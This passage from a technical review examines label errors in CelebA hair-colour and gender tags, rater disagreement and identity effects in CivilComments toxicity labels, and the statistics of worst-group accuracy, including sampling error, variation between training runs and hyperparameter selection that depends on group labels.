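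The gender labels are more reliable, at least as a record of how people look to others. The error counts in the table are too low to support the claim in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) that these labels are often incorrect. The estimates range from no errors among 50 "male" labels to 4.2 percent among 500. Lingenfelter checked gender against the celebrity's name, while Wu and colleagues' annotators judged from a cropped face, so they may have counted some correct labels as errors. Checking against names is also imperfect, because *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* found photographs of Jennifer Lopez grouped with those of Jennifer Driver, and some people listed under two spellings. A person listed twice could be in both the training and test sets, even though the official split is by person.

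Lingenfelter also used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistent the labels are across photographs of the same person. Kappa is one for perfect agreement and zero for the agreement expected by chance. Male scored 0.98 and Blond_Hair 0.57. The lower score for hair is only weak evidence of errors, since celebrities dye their hair.

### Error rates per image

The most alarming error figures for CelebA count images with at least one wrong label, so they are weak evidence of how often hair colour is mislabelled. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 random images, judged 15 to be mislabelled, and estimated that the whole collection contains about 30,000 such images. With a sample of 100, the true share could be from about 9 to 24 percent.

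They also trained a network to predict the tags and ranked the images by how strongly its predictions contradicted the annotations. They found errors in 67 of the 100 most suspect images. That is about 4.5 times the rate for images picked at random, but the 67 percent applies only to images that the method singled out.

The audit covered the attributes for wearing a necklace, necktie or eyeglasses, having no beard, and smiling. The network's accuracy figures also include earrings and hats, but neither the audit nor the figures cover Blond_Hair or Male.

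A rate per image also grows with the number of tags. If each of $n$ tags is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one wrong}) = 1 - (1 - e)^n.$$

If errors are independent across tags, an error rate of 3.2 percent per tag gives 15 percent of images at least one error among five tags, and 73 percent at least one among forty. Independence is a simplification, but the calculation shows that "15 percent of images" can describe tags that are each about 97 percent correct.

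Lingenfelter estimated that 34.3 percent of images have at least one wrong label among the seven attributes he examined, and the later paper *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) also puts the share at one third or more. Most of these errors are in the labels for mouths and jewellery, and very few are in the gender label. For example, 86 of 400 photographs without the label Mouth_Slightly_Open showed an open mouth.

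The errors his audit found were systematic. All 56 photographs wrongly labelled as showing a necktie were of men, most of them in a collared shirt and coat, and 100 of the 102 wrong necklace labels were on women. Annotators apparently relied on what usually goes with a necktie or a necklace. If they judged hair colour the same way, they might have been less likely to label a man blond than a woman with the same shade of hair, and the labels would contain the bias that the benchmark is supposed to detect in networks.

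### Photographs near the decision boundary

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, looked for hair-colour label errors among images a network was unsure about. They trained a network on the standard task with ERM and collected the training images for which its raw score for either class was close to zero. This gave 3,839 of the 162,770 training images (2.4 percent), which included 1,137 of the network's 2,063 training errors (55.1 percent).

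O'Mahony and colleagues then asked BLIP, a model that captions images and answers questions about them, "Is this person blonde?" Its answer contradicted the label for 1,679 of the 3,839 images. They checked a random sample of six disputed images and judged four to be clear mislabels and two to show a debatable hair colour.

These numbers do not give an error rate for CelebA. The disputed images make up 44 percent of the selection, but a network tends to have low confidence on images with wrong or doubtful labels, so the selection contains far more of them than a random sample would. Dividing 1,679 by the whole training set gives 1 percent, but this leaves out every wrong label the network had fitted with confidence. Both figures also count BLIP's mistakes as label errors. BLIP may itself associate blond hair with women, in which case some correctly labelled blond men would be counted as errors.

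O'Mahony and colleagues set the disputed images aside and sorted the other 2,160 into three clusters by how the network represented them. Judging by 50 images from each, the first cluster contained images with strange lighting, visual artefacts or unusual hair colours. The second contained women with auburn hair or hair between blond and brown. The third contained clearly blond people, many of them men, with features such as short or tightly tied-back hair or a large chin. O'Mahony and colleagues and BLIP agreed that the people in this third cluster were blond, so label errors are hard to blame for the network's trouble with them and do not fully explain its failure on blond men.

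### Mistakes and unclear categories

The label "blond" on a black-haired man is a mistake that anyone who looks at the picture can correct. But a woman with dark blond hair may have no correct label, because CelebA does not define the boundary between blond and brown. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed more often about brown hair (284 photographs in 1,000) and black hair (232) than about blond. The original annotators had the same difficulty. Lingenfelter found that 2.3 percent of the images with a hair-colour label have more than one, most often brown together with either black or blond.

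Dyed hair can be two colours at once, as when someone has dark roots and bleached ends. Greying hair can look blond in warm light, and stage lighting can make any hair look yellow or blue. When a person's real hair colour differs from the colour in the picture, the published description of CelebA does not say which one the label records. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* notes that some people in the datasets it examined, including CelebA, appear only in black-and-white photographs. An annotator would have to guess their hair colour from brightness or remember it from elsewhere.

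CelebA labels every photograph "blond" or "not blond", even when a hat hides the hair completely. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with mouths hidden behind microphones and added a third value, "information not visible", which hair colour would also need.

Leaving doubtful cases unlabelled seems to make the labels more accurate. *MAAD-Face* used a classifier trained on CelebA to label a different collection of faces, and left an attribute undefined where the classifier had low confidence. Its evaluators agreed with all 100 of the blond and not-blond labels they checked, compared with 94 of 100 in CelebA. The samples are small and the photographs differ, but the result fits the idea that many of CelebA's apparent errors are borderline cases. *SpurLens* (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether people in CelebA were blond. In many cases where the model's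 answer differed from the label, *SpurLens* found that the hair colour was ambiguous even to humans.

Correcting plain mistakes would make the benchmark more accurate, but further checking will not make two careful people agree on whether dark blond hair counts as blond. A network that draws the line slightly differently from the labelling company will lose points even when its predictions are reasonable.

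### How errors can contaminate the blond men

Even rare errors can do a lot of damage to the smallest group. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the annotators had mistaken 1 percent of dark-haired men for blond. With 66,874 men labelled "not blond" in training, this would put about 670 dark-haired men into a group of only 1,387. In general, the share of a blond group that does not belong there is about

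$$\frac{f \cdot N_{\text{not blond}}}{N_{\text{labelled blond}}},$$

where $f$ is the error rate among people who are not blond, and the two counts are for the same gender. For men this comes to 48 percent. For women, the same 1 percent would misplace about 720 photographs in a group of 22,880, or 3 percent. A method such as group DRO, which gives blond men extra weight, would give that weight to the mistakes as well.

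The true rate $f$ for men is probably well below 1 percent. At 1 percent, about 75 of the 180 "blond men" in the test set would have dark hair, and a network that classified every photograph correctly would score only 58 percent on them. Group DRO reaches almost 87 percent, which would be very hard if so many of the labels were wrong. *SpurLens* also reports that Qwen2-VL, with no training on the task, matched 96.6 percent of the labels on blond men. If all the remaining labels were wrong, $f$ would be less than 0.1 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because a model that classifies too many people as blond would also match most of these labels.

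Errors in the opposite direction are harder to notice. Suppose 1 percent of the men labelled "not blond" are actually blond. These 670 photographs would hardly change the measured accuracy on not-blond men, but about a third of the blond men in the training set would be labelled "not blond", and a network would learn from them to answer "not blond" for blond men. Part of what looks like a shortcut would then be the network accurately learning wrong labels. The audits do not report hair-colour errors separately for men and women, so the size of this effect is unknown. *MAAD-Face*'s 50 blond photographs, for instance, probably included about three men.

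Wrong gender labels could also contaminate the "blond men" group. If 4.2 percent of the "male" labels in training were on women, as in Wu and colleagues' sample, and a quarter of those women were blond, about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women. Lingenfelter's rate of 1.25 percent would give about 210. Both numbers assume that women mislabeled as men are blond as often as other women, which may well be false. These errors would tend to raise worst-group accuracy, because a network that associates blond hair with women would classify these photographs correctly. They also affect methods and measures that use the attribute. One such measure is K, Bell and colleagues' score for how difficult spurious correlation makes a task, which became less reliable when they added noise to the attribute labels.

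### Corrected labels

Recent studies still use the original hair-colour labels. *HSFM*, for example, lists the same numbers of blond men as earlier studies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes the labels as inconsistent and partly inaccurate, and concludes that the methods it tests need some robustness to noise. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), whose method addresses both problems together, also uses the usual blond-hair task as a test.

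Wu and colleagues published corrected labels only for Mouth_Slightly_Open. They checked 60,858 images by hand and used agreement among several classifiers to decide which of the rest needed attention. Their corrections raised the share of images labelled as showing an open mouth from 48 to 63 percent. They also dropped 166 images as unusable and marked 797 as not showing the mouth.

They then trained four kinds of network on the old and new labels. Accuracy was about 94 percent for networks trained and tested on the original labels, and about 95 percent for those trained and tested on the corrected labels. It fell to between 85 and 86 percent when they trained on the original labels and tested on the corrected ones, because the networks had learned the original annotators' idea of an open mouth. Anyone who relabels hair colour should therefore correct the training set as well as the test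 set. The effect would probably be smaller for hair, since about a fifth of the photographs originally marked as not showing an open mouth were mislabelled.

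## Disagreement among raters in CivilComments

Toxicity, unlike a bird's species, is a matter of opinion, because people differ in what makes them want to leave a conversation. A CivilComments toxicity label therefore records the majority opinion of the few raters who happened to see the comment.

Carelessness causes some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their choice of label. For each pair of annotators, it divides the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. For posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, this overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Annotators who disagreed had mostly noticed the same words and judged them differently.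 But a careless annotator might also highlight the one obvious slur in a post, so some of the disagreement could still be error.

### What a fresh panel would decide

With ten raters, five toxic votes make a comment toxic and four do not. Suppose that 40 percent of all potential raters would call a certain comment toxic, and that the original panel split four to six, so its label is non-toxic. A fresh panel of ten would flip the label with probability

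$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{10-k} \approx 0.37.$$

The same calculation for other comments, and for panels of four, gives the following chances of a toxic label. A tie counts as toxic.

| Share of potential raters who find the comment toxic | Panel of ten | Panel of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 20% | 3% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 37% | 52% |
| 50% | 62% | 69% |
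| 60% | 83% | 82% |

The column for four raters matters because many comments had only four. Koh and colleagues write that at least ten people reviewed each comment, and other descriptions of the dataset repeat this. But Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, counted the raters in the released files for 1.25 million comments in reply threads and found that 66 percent had exactly four. Jigsaw seems to have added raters when the first four disagreed, so fewer comments were left with a split vote among four raters than the column suggests. The comments in WILDS may also have had more raters than the rest. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found one comment with 4,936 raters. Its toxicity score is far more precise than the score of a comment with three raters, which can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one, but the benchmark treats their labels alike.

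Chance affects the toxic class most, because it is small. Suppose a tenth of all comments are ones that 30 percent of people would find toxic. Panels of ten raters would label 15 percent of these toxic, which is 1.5 percent of all comments and about an eighth of the toxic class in WILDS. A classifier that always predicted the majority opinion of the public would label that 1.5 percent non-toxic, and those predictions would count as errors.

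Yue also measured how well one randomly chosen rater agrees with the majority of a comment's other raters. The single rater caught 59.5 percent of the comments that the others found toxic, and flagged 6.5 percent of the rest. *Jury Learning* (2022) summarizes earlier research with a similar result. On a toxicity task, more than a third of annotators on average disagreed with any toxic label, even after a correction for noise. A classifier can do better than one rater because it learns the average opinion from many thousands of votes. Still, a classifier that misses 40 percent of toxic comments may be no worse than a typical human, and it isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

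Raters' labels also depend on what they can see. Yue analyses 9,903 replies that Xenos and colleagues later gave to five new raters. Unlike the original raters, the new ones also saw the comment that each reply answered. The original raters had labelled 7.2 percent of these replies toxic and the new ones only 1.2 percent, so at least five in six of the original toxic labels changed. Context may not explain the whole drop, because the raters were also different people, but the drop is much larger than any difference that researchers have found between demographic groups on these comments.

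### Who the raters are

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* tested whether raters' identities affect their judgments of CivilComments. It used 25,500 comments, of which 8,500 mention Black people, 8,500 mention LGBTQ people, and 8,500 mention neither. The raters were Americans aged 18 to 35 in three pools: one identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, for a total of 382,500 ratings.

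The pools differed little on average. The table shows each pool's odds of choosing a more severe rating, relative to the control pool:

| Judgment | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

If the control pool called 20 percent of comments toxic, odds 1.04 times as high would mean that the LGBTQ pool called just under 21 percent toxic. Replacing one pool with another would therefore hardly change the overall share of toxic labels.

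Averages can hide opposite shifts on individual comments. Four of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, and no control rater did. These examples come from the hundred comments with the largest differences, so they don't show how common such disagreement is.

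On a scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic), the control pool's average rating differed from that of each of the other pools by at least a point on about 12 percent of comments. But panels of five also differ by chance. If opinion on a comment is evenly split between "toxic" (−1) and "not toxic", two panels from the same pool will differ by at least a point 11 percent of the time. Most comments are less divisive than that, so chance probably explains only part of the 12 percent. The ratings are public, so one could estimate how much by shuffling each comment's fifteen ratings among the pools.

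Of the comments on which the pools differed by a point or more, 71 percent mentioned an identity, compared with about 49 percent of those on which the pools agreed exactly. Two thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the two groups by design, so 71 percent is only slightly higher than expected, but 49 percent is well below that rate. Raters' identities may matter more for comments that mention an identity, or everyone may find such comments harder to judge.

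Researchers have also recruited raters by background for other collections. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) selected raters by politics as well as race, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. The 173 participants gave 3,171 ratings. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings from 828 annotators on posts about eight groups, with half the ratings from members of the group concerned. That design suits the question better than the three pools do, because it always compares members of the group with non-members. Nobody seems to have applied it to all eight identities in CivilComments.

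### Language models as raters

Large language models can cheaply provide a second set of labels from written instructions alone. Yue gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same four answer options and definitions that the original raters received. Haiku labelled all 1.25 million comments, and Sonnet labelled a sample of 60,668. The table compares both models with the single human rater. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement with the majority label.

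| Judge | All comments flagged | Toxic comments flagged | Non-toxic comments flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |

The models flagged far more comments than the crowd did, and they agreed with the crowd less than an individual rater did. When Yue instead asked the models for scores from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the crowd had, kappa rose to 0.31 for Haiku and 0.33 for Sonnet, still below the individual rater's kappa.

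Part of the difference comes from the word "you" and related words. Haiku flagged 12 percent of the non-toxic comments with no such words and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively. Relabelling CivilComments with these models would therefore replace the crowd's opinion with one that has a known bias of its own.

Language models also reflect some people's opinions better than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with annotators from several content-moderation datasets. On three of the four sources used for profiling, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. Telling a model whose opinion to imitate does not reliably fix this. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), whose toxicity data come from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, reports that describing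 a rater by more attributes can reduce a model's agreement with people.

### Errors in the identity labels

Raters also disagree about whether a comment refers to a group such as Muslims, although this is a more factual question than whether the comment is toxic. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) had at least five people mark the identities in each of 337 CivilComments examples. Their agreement was only about 0.40 on Gwet's AC1, another score that corrects for chance, but it rose to 0.76 when software highlighted possible identity words. Agreement on ordinary comments may be higher, because Klu and Sethi chose the examples partly to bring out differences between automatic methods. The improvement doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate, since people may simply have accepted the highlighted words.

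Raters can miss even an obvious mention of an identity in a long comment, and a word like "black" can be ambiguous because it may describe a person or a car. Implied identities are harder to spot. "He and his husband asked the baker for a cake" contains no word for gay people, so a word list would miss it and a rater might too. The benchmark puts a comment in the group for an implied identity only if enough of its raters notice the mention.

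When a comment contains a reclaimed word or a quoted slur, its identity label may be right while its toxicity label is doubtful. A rater who knows "queer" only as an insult may vote "toxic" on a comment whose writer uses the word to describe himself. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites earlier research in which Perspective was more likely to give high toxicity scores to harmless tweets by drag queens than to tweets by known white supremacists. Similarly, a comment that repeats a slur to condemn it refers to the group and contains an offensive word, but attacks nobody. The Contextual Abuse Dataset, which Yue also uses, has separate categories for slurs and for replies that oppose abuse. CivilComments has neither, so researchers cannot easily check how its raters treated such comments.

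*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) restores the 1,551,515 comments that were never rated for identity, but only as extra training text, without toxicity labels or groups. Models helped choose which comments raters would check for identities, so identity mentions that the models missed, perhaps especially implied ones, are probably rarer in the benchmark than in the original discussions.

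Errors in identity labels should distort worst-group accuracy less than errors in toxicity labels do. Suppose that a tenth of the comments in a group do not mention the identity, and that a classifier gets 90 percent of these right but only 70 percent of the comments that do mention it. The group's measured accuracy would be 72 percent, only two points too high. Under the 16-group scheme, a comment drops out of the score if raters miss the only identity it mentions. This should change the score little unless the missed comments are unusually easy or hard to classify.

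### Bias in the model or in the labels

Koh and colleagues' group DRO models flagged non-toxic comments as toxic almost four times as often when the comments mentioned Black people as when they mentioned Christians. The models may have given too much weight to the mention of Black people, or the raters may have judged comments about Black people more harshly and the models learned to do the same.

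A classifier that copies the raters can still produce false positives, even though the raters' own labels define what counts as one, because panels are inconsistent. Suppose panels label a certain kind of sarcastic comment toxic 45 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the time when it names a group. A classifier that has learned these rates exactly will call such a comment toxic only when it names a group. For 45 of every 100 that do, the panel's label is non-toxic, and the benchmark counts the classifier's answer as a false positive. It counts the other 55 answers as correct, so much of the raters' harshness never appears as an error.

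The same thing happens if the raters are right and sarcasm about that group is more often hostile. A group with more toxic and borderline comments will tend to have more false positives even if nobody is biased. Borkan and colleagues list raters' biases as one possible source of bias in models, along with who comments and how researchers select comments for labelling.

To avoid depending on raters, Borkan and colleagues also tested Jigsaw's classifiers on 77,000 sentences generated from templates, whose correct labels do not depend on the identity named. They calculated how often a toxic sentence without a given identity word scored higher than a harmless sentence with it. For "homosexual", the rate was 43 percent with the early classifier, which is worse than guessing, and 91 percent with the later version, trained with the added Wikipedia text. The added text corrected much of the bias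 while the existing labels stayed the same, which suggests that the early model had seen too few harmless mentions. However, extra harmless examples would also weaken the effect of biased labels, so the result fits both explanations.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* comes closer to separating them, because it varied the labels and kept the comments the same. It trained one model on each pool's ratings and ran a similar template test on all three. Compared with the control pool's model, the LGBTQ pool's model treated harmless sentences with "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim" more fairly, and those with "gay" slightly more fairly. The African American pool's model did better than the control on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Raters' opinions therefore seem to affect how a model treats identity words, but with only one model per pool, some of these differences could come from random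 variation in training.

Yue's experiments on "you" show how to test whether a model relies too heavily on a word. Among comments that no rater had found objectionable in any way, Haiku flagged 8 percent of those without "you" and 43 percent of those with four or more such words. Changing "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread lowered the share Haiku flagged from 28 to 20 percent. No people rated the rewritten comments, so it is unknown how much the change would have affected human ratings.

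The direct test for identity mentions would be to replace the group named in comments where the mention is incidental, then have both a classifier and new raters judge the two versions. If the raters' votes shifted as much as the classifier's scores, the classifier would be reproducing human judgments. It would be overusing the mention if only its scores shifted. Klu and Sethi removed and replaced identity terms in CivilComments to see how often a model's prediction changed, but they tested only models, and nobody appears to have run the test with human raters.

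The public ratings from the three pools already allow a partial check. Researchers could select the comments that all fifteen raters found harmless and compare a classifier's false-positive rate on those that mention a demographic group with its rate on those that don't. Doubtful test labels could not explain any remaining gap. The classifier might still have learned from biased training labels to flag such mentions, and ruling that out would require training several models on each pool's ratings.

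## Worst-group accuracy and its measurement error

Wrong and disputed labels can make a benchmark score misleading. Sampling error can too, because researchers estimate the score from a limited number of test examples, and the group with the lowest accuracy, which determines the score, is often one of the smallest.

For a group $g$ with $n_g$ test examples, the group's accuracy and the resulting worst-group accuracy (WGA) are

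$$\text{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i], \qquad \text{WGA} = \min_g \text{acc}_g.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's prediction for example $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the prediction matches the label and zero otherwise.

### What the minimum guarantees

After a group shift, in which the same groups take new shares $\beta_g$, accuracy cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy:

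$$\sum_g \beta_g\,\text{acc}_g \;\ge\; \sum_g \beta_g\,\text{WGA} = \text{WGA}.$$

A Waterbirds classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 90 percent would still be right at least 90 percent of the time if most waterbirds were pictured on land, provided the kinds of images within each group stayed the same. If the land backgrounds changed from bamboo to snow-covered pines, accuracy could fall below 90 percent, even though the birds would still count as "waterbirds on land".

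The guarantee also covers only the named groups. Sagawa and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They argue that preparing a model for every distribution close to the training data makes it overly pessimistic, because some of those distributions are implausible. Naming groups keeps the possible shifts realistic, provided the researcher knows which shifts to expect.

A high score can hide a complete failure inside a named group. If a subset makes up a share $s$ of a group with accuracy $A$, its own accuracy can be as low as

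$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-A}{s}\right).$$

If a group's accuracy $A$ is 90 percent, the classifier could still be wrong on every example in a subset that makes up a tenth of the group. The Waterbirds test set has 642 photographs of waterbirds on land, about 14 per species. A classifier with 90 percent accuracy on these photographs makes 64 errors, enough to misclassify every photograph of four species.

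### Averages that hide the worst group

Take a Waterbirds classifier that is right on 99 percent of landbirds on land, 90 percent of landbirds on water, 70 percent of waterbirds on land and 96 percent of waterbirds on water. Its adjusted average accuracy, weighted by training shares, is

$$0.730 \cdot 99 + 0.038 \cdot 90 + 0.012 \cdot 70 + 0.220 \cdot 96 \approx 97.7.$$

Other weights give the same classifier very different scores:

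| Measure | Weight of each group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted average accuracy | Its share of the training set | 97.7% |
| Plain test average | Its share of the test set | 92.0% |
| Group-balanced average | One quarter | 88.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | All the weight on the worst group | 70.0% |

Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 70 to 90 percent would add only 0.2 points to the adjusted average. Papers also use different names for these measures. Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for the group-balanced average, which in this example is almost nine points lower than the adjusted average.

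### Sampling error

A classifier's accuracy on a test set differs by chance from the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar examples. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the $n$ test examples are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of this difference, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 88 percent on the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the true accuracy could easily be from 83 to 93 percent. A score of 85 percent on the 642 test images of waterbirds on land has a standard error of 1.4 points. The standard error would be about 4.5 points if Sagawa and colleagues had left the test set as skewed as the training set.

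The standard error of 2.4 points for CelebA is probably too low, because a network that misclassifies one photograph of a man is likely to misclassify other photographs of him. If the 180 photographs showed 45 men, four times each, and the errors on any two photographs of the same man had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 3.8 points.

Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of this kind beside their scores. On CelebA, group DRO reached 88.9 percent and ERM 47.8 percent, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Upweighting, which samples every group equally often during training, reached 83.3 percent. Group DRO's lead of 5.6 points over upweighting has a standard error of about 3.6 points if the two models' errors are independent, so it could well be due to chance. On Waterbirds, the lead was 3.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

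Comparing two models on the same photographs can be more precise, because they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Suppose two CelebA classifiers disagree on 15 of the 180 blond men, and one is right on 12 of these and the other on 3. Their accuracies differ by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with about 3.4 if their errors were independent. This calculation requires each model's answer for every photograph, which a table of accuracies doesn't provide.

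### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same network with a different random seed also changes the score. Koh and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments had a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs, compared with 0.1 points for its average accuracy.

The table compares the variation between runs with sampling error and with the differences between methods. The figures for variation between runs come from Idrissi and colleagues, who trained seven methods five times each. The last column is the standard deviation that Bell and colleagues found across 22 methods. All figures except the group sizes are in percentage points.

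| Dataset | Test examples in the group | Standard error | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 642 (waterbirds on land) | 1.4 at 85% | 0.2 to 3.4 | 5.3 |
| CelebA | 180 (blond men) | 2.4 at 88% | 1.1 to 7.7 | 13.9 |
| CivilComments | 520 (toxic, other religions) | 2.0 at 70% | 0.6 to 3.0 | 8.1 |

The CivilComments row mixes two versions of the data, because Bell and colleagues used a version with 71,854 test comments, about half as many as in WILDS.

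All three benchmarks can separate good methods from poor ones, but they are much less able to rank the good ones. Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two simpler methods that also use group labels in training. One discards examples until all groups are equally large, and the other samples the groups equally often. On each dataset, the three methods' average scores were within 3 points of each other and did not differ significantly.

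Averaging over more runs reduces only part of the error. The method that discards examples scored 85.6 percent on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. Averaging five runs cuts this variation to about one point. But every run is scored on the same 180 images of blond men, so a sampling error of up to 2.6 points remains however many runs are averaged. The "plus or minus" in most results tables covers only the variation between runs.

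Picking the best of many methods adds a further, upward error. If ten methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of two points, the highest score would be about three points above the true value on average. Methods tested on the same photographs share some of their error, which reduces this effect, but beating the previous record by one or two points is still weak evidence of a better method.

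### Why the minimum is biased downward

Measured worst-group accuracy is, on average, lower than the true accuracy of the worst group. Each group's measured accuracy is as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest measurement tends to come from a group whose accuracy was underestimated. If all groups have the same true accuracy and standard error, the expected shortfall is 1.03 standard errors with four groups and 1.77 with sixteen.

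The groups in CivilComments differ in size, so their standard errors differ too. If a classifier's true accuracy were 75 percent on every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 73.2 percent under the 16-group scheme and 74.6 percent under the coarse four-group scheme. The coarse scheme has the smaller bias because it has fewer groups and each contains more than 6,000 test comments.

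These figures assume that every group is equally hard, which is when the bias is largest. When one group's accuracy is far below the rest, that group scores lowest in almost every sample and the bias nearly disappears. The bias therefore tends to affect group DRO, which tries to equalize accuracy across groups, more than ERM, which usually leaves one group with much lower accuracy. A Waterbirds classifier with a true accuracy of 90 percent in all four groups would lose about one point of measured worst-group accuracy, so the benchmark slightly understates how much methods like group DRO gain over ERM.

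### The ceiling from wrong labels

If a share $e$ of a group's test labels is wrong at random, unlike the species errors in Waterbirds, a perfect classifier scores $1 - e$. An imperfect classifier also gets some undeserved credit when its own mistake happens to match a wrong label. With two classes and a true accuracy of $c$, its expected score is

$$(1-e)\,c + e\,(1-c) = e + (1-2e)\,c.$$

Random label errors lower the maximum expected accuracy and shrink the differences between classifiers' scores. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95 percent and one that predicts the true label 90 percent of the time scores 86 percent, so a ten-point gap becomes nine.

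Label errors limit every method's score in the same way, so they affect comparisons between methods less than they affect the interpretation of a single score. Suppose 10 percent of the labels for blond men were wrong, compared with 1 percent in the other groups. A classifier that always identified hair colour correctly would then score 90 percent on blond men and 99 percent on everyone else, a gap that looks just like mild reliance on gender.

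Koh and colleagues found such a case while looking for further datasets, when they tried to predict whether people whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups. The groups with the worst results made up more than 90 percent of the data, and training models specifically on them did not reduce the differences. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

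### Choosing settings with group labels

Many methods are said to need no group labels in training, but their developers usually choose the learning rate, penalty on large weights and stopping time that together give the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Computing that score requires a group label for every validation example.

These choices can matter more than the method. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on Waterbirds in three ways:

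| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 passes through the data | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The three models rank in the opposite order on average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. A researcher without group labels who picked the model with the highest average would get the one that performs worst on minority groups.

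Idrissi and colleagues measured how much group labels in the validation set help. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and chose among them by either worst-group or average validation accuracy. Choosing by the average lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. These losses are averages over the three datasets and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. ERM lost 15.6 points and group DRO, which uses group labels in training, lost 14.9, so having the labels in training did not make up for their absence in validation. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

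Even with group labels, choosing a model involves luck. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced the classes on CivilComments by resampling, the five best hyperparameter combinations had worst-group test accuracies ranging from 52.6 to 68.3 percent. The Waterbirds validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 90 percent on that group has a standard error of 2.6 points.

In their tests of MaskTune, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list CelebA results for three methods that train without group labels, both with and without those labels in the validation set. CVaR DRO minimizes the loss on the hardest share of examples, whatever their group. Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on easy cues and gives a second network more of the examples that the first gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, then trains another on data that repeats the examples the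 first got wrong many times. The last column of the table adds results from Yang and colleagues, who also withheld group labels but chose each model by worst-class accuracy, the lower of its accuracies on blond and not-blond people.

| Method | Group labels in validation | No group labels in validation | No group labels, chosen by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% | 60.2% |
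| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% | 53.0% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 81.1% | 40.6% | 48.3% |

Without group labels, the three methods lost between 28 and 53 points in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' comparison. All three then did worse than ERM, the method they were designed to improve on, which is listed at 47.2 percent. That ERM figure may also have benefited from group labels. It is credited to Sagawa and colleagues, who report 41.1 percent with standard settings and 47.8 percent when they used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. The three methods still scored below 41.1 percent.

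MaskTune reached 78.0 percent without group labels in training or validation, close to the best result that the three other methods achieved with them. The comparison lists the same average accuracy for each of those three methods in both settings. Selecting a different model should normally change the average too, so some of these figures were probably copied from one setting to the other. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tried several thresholds for how much of an image MaskTune should black out. If researchers choose among such options by their results on known minority groups, the final method depends on group labels even though its training code doesn't use them.

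### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

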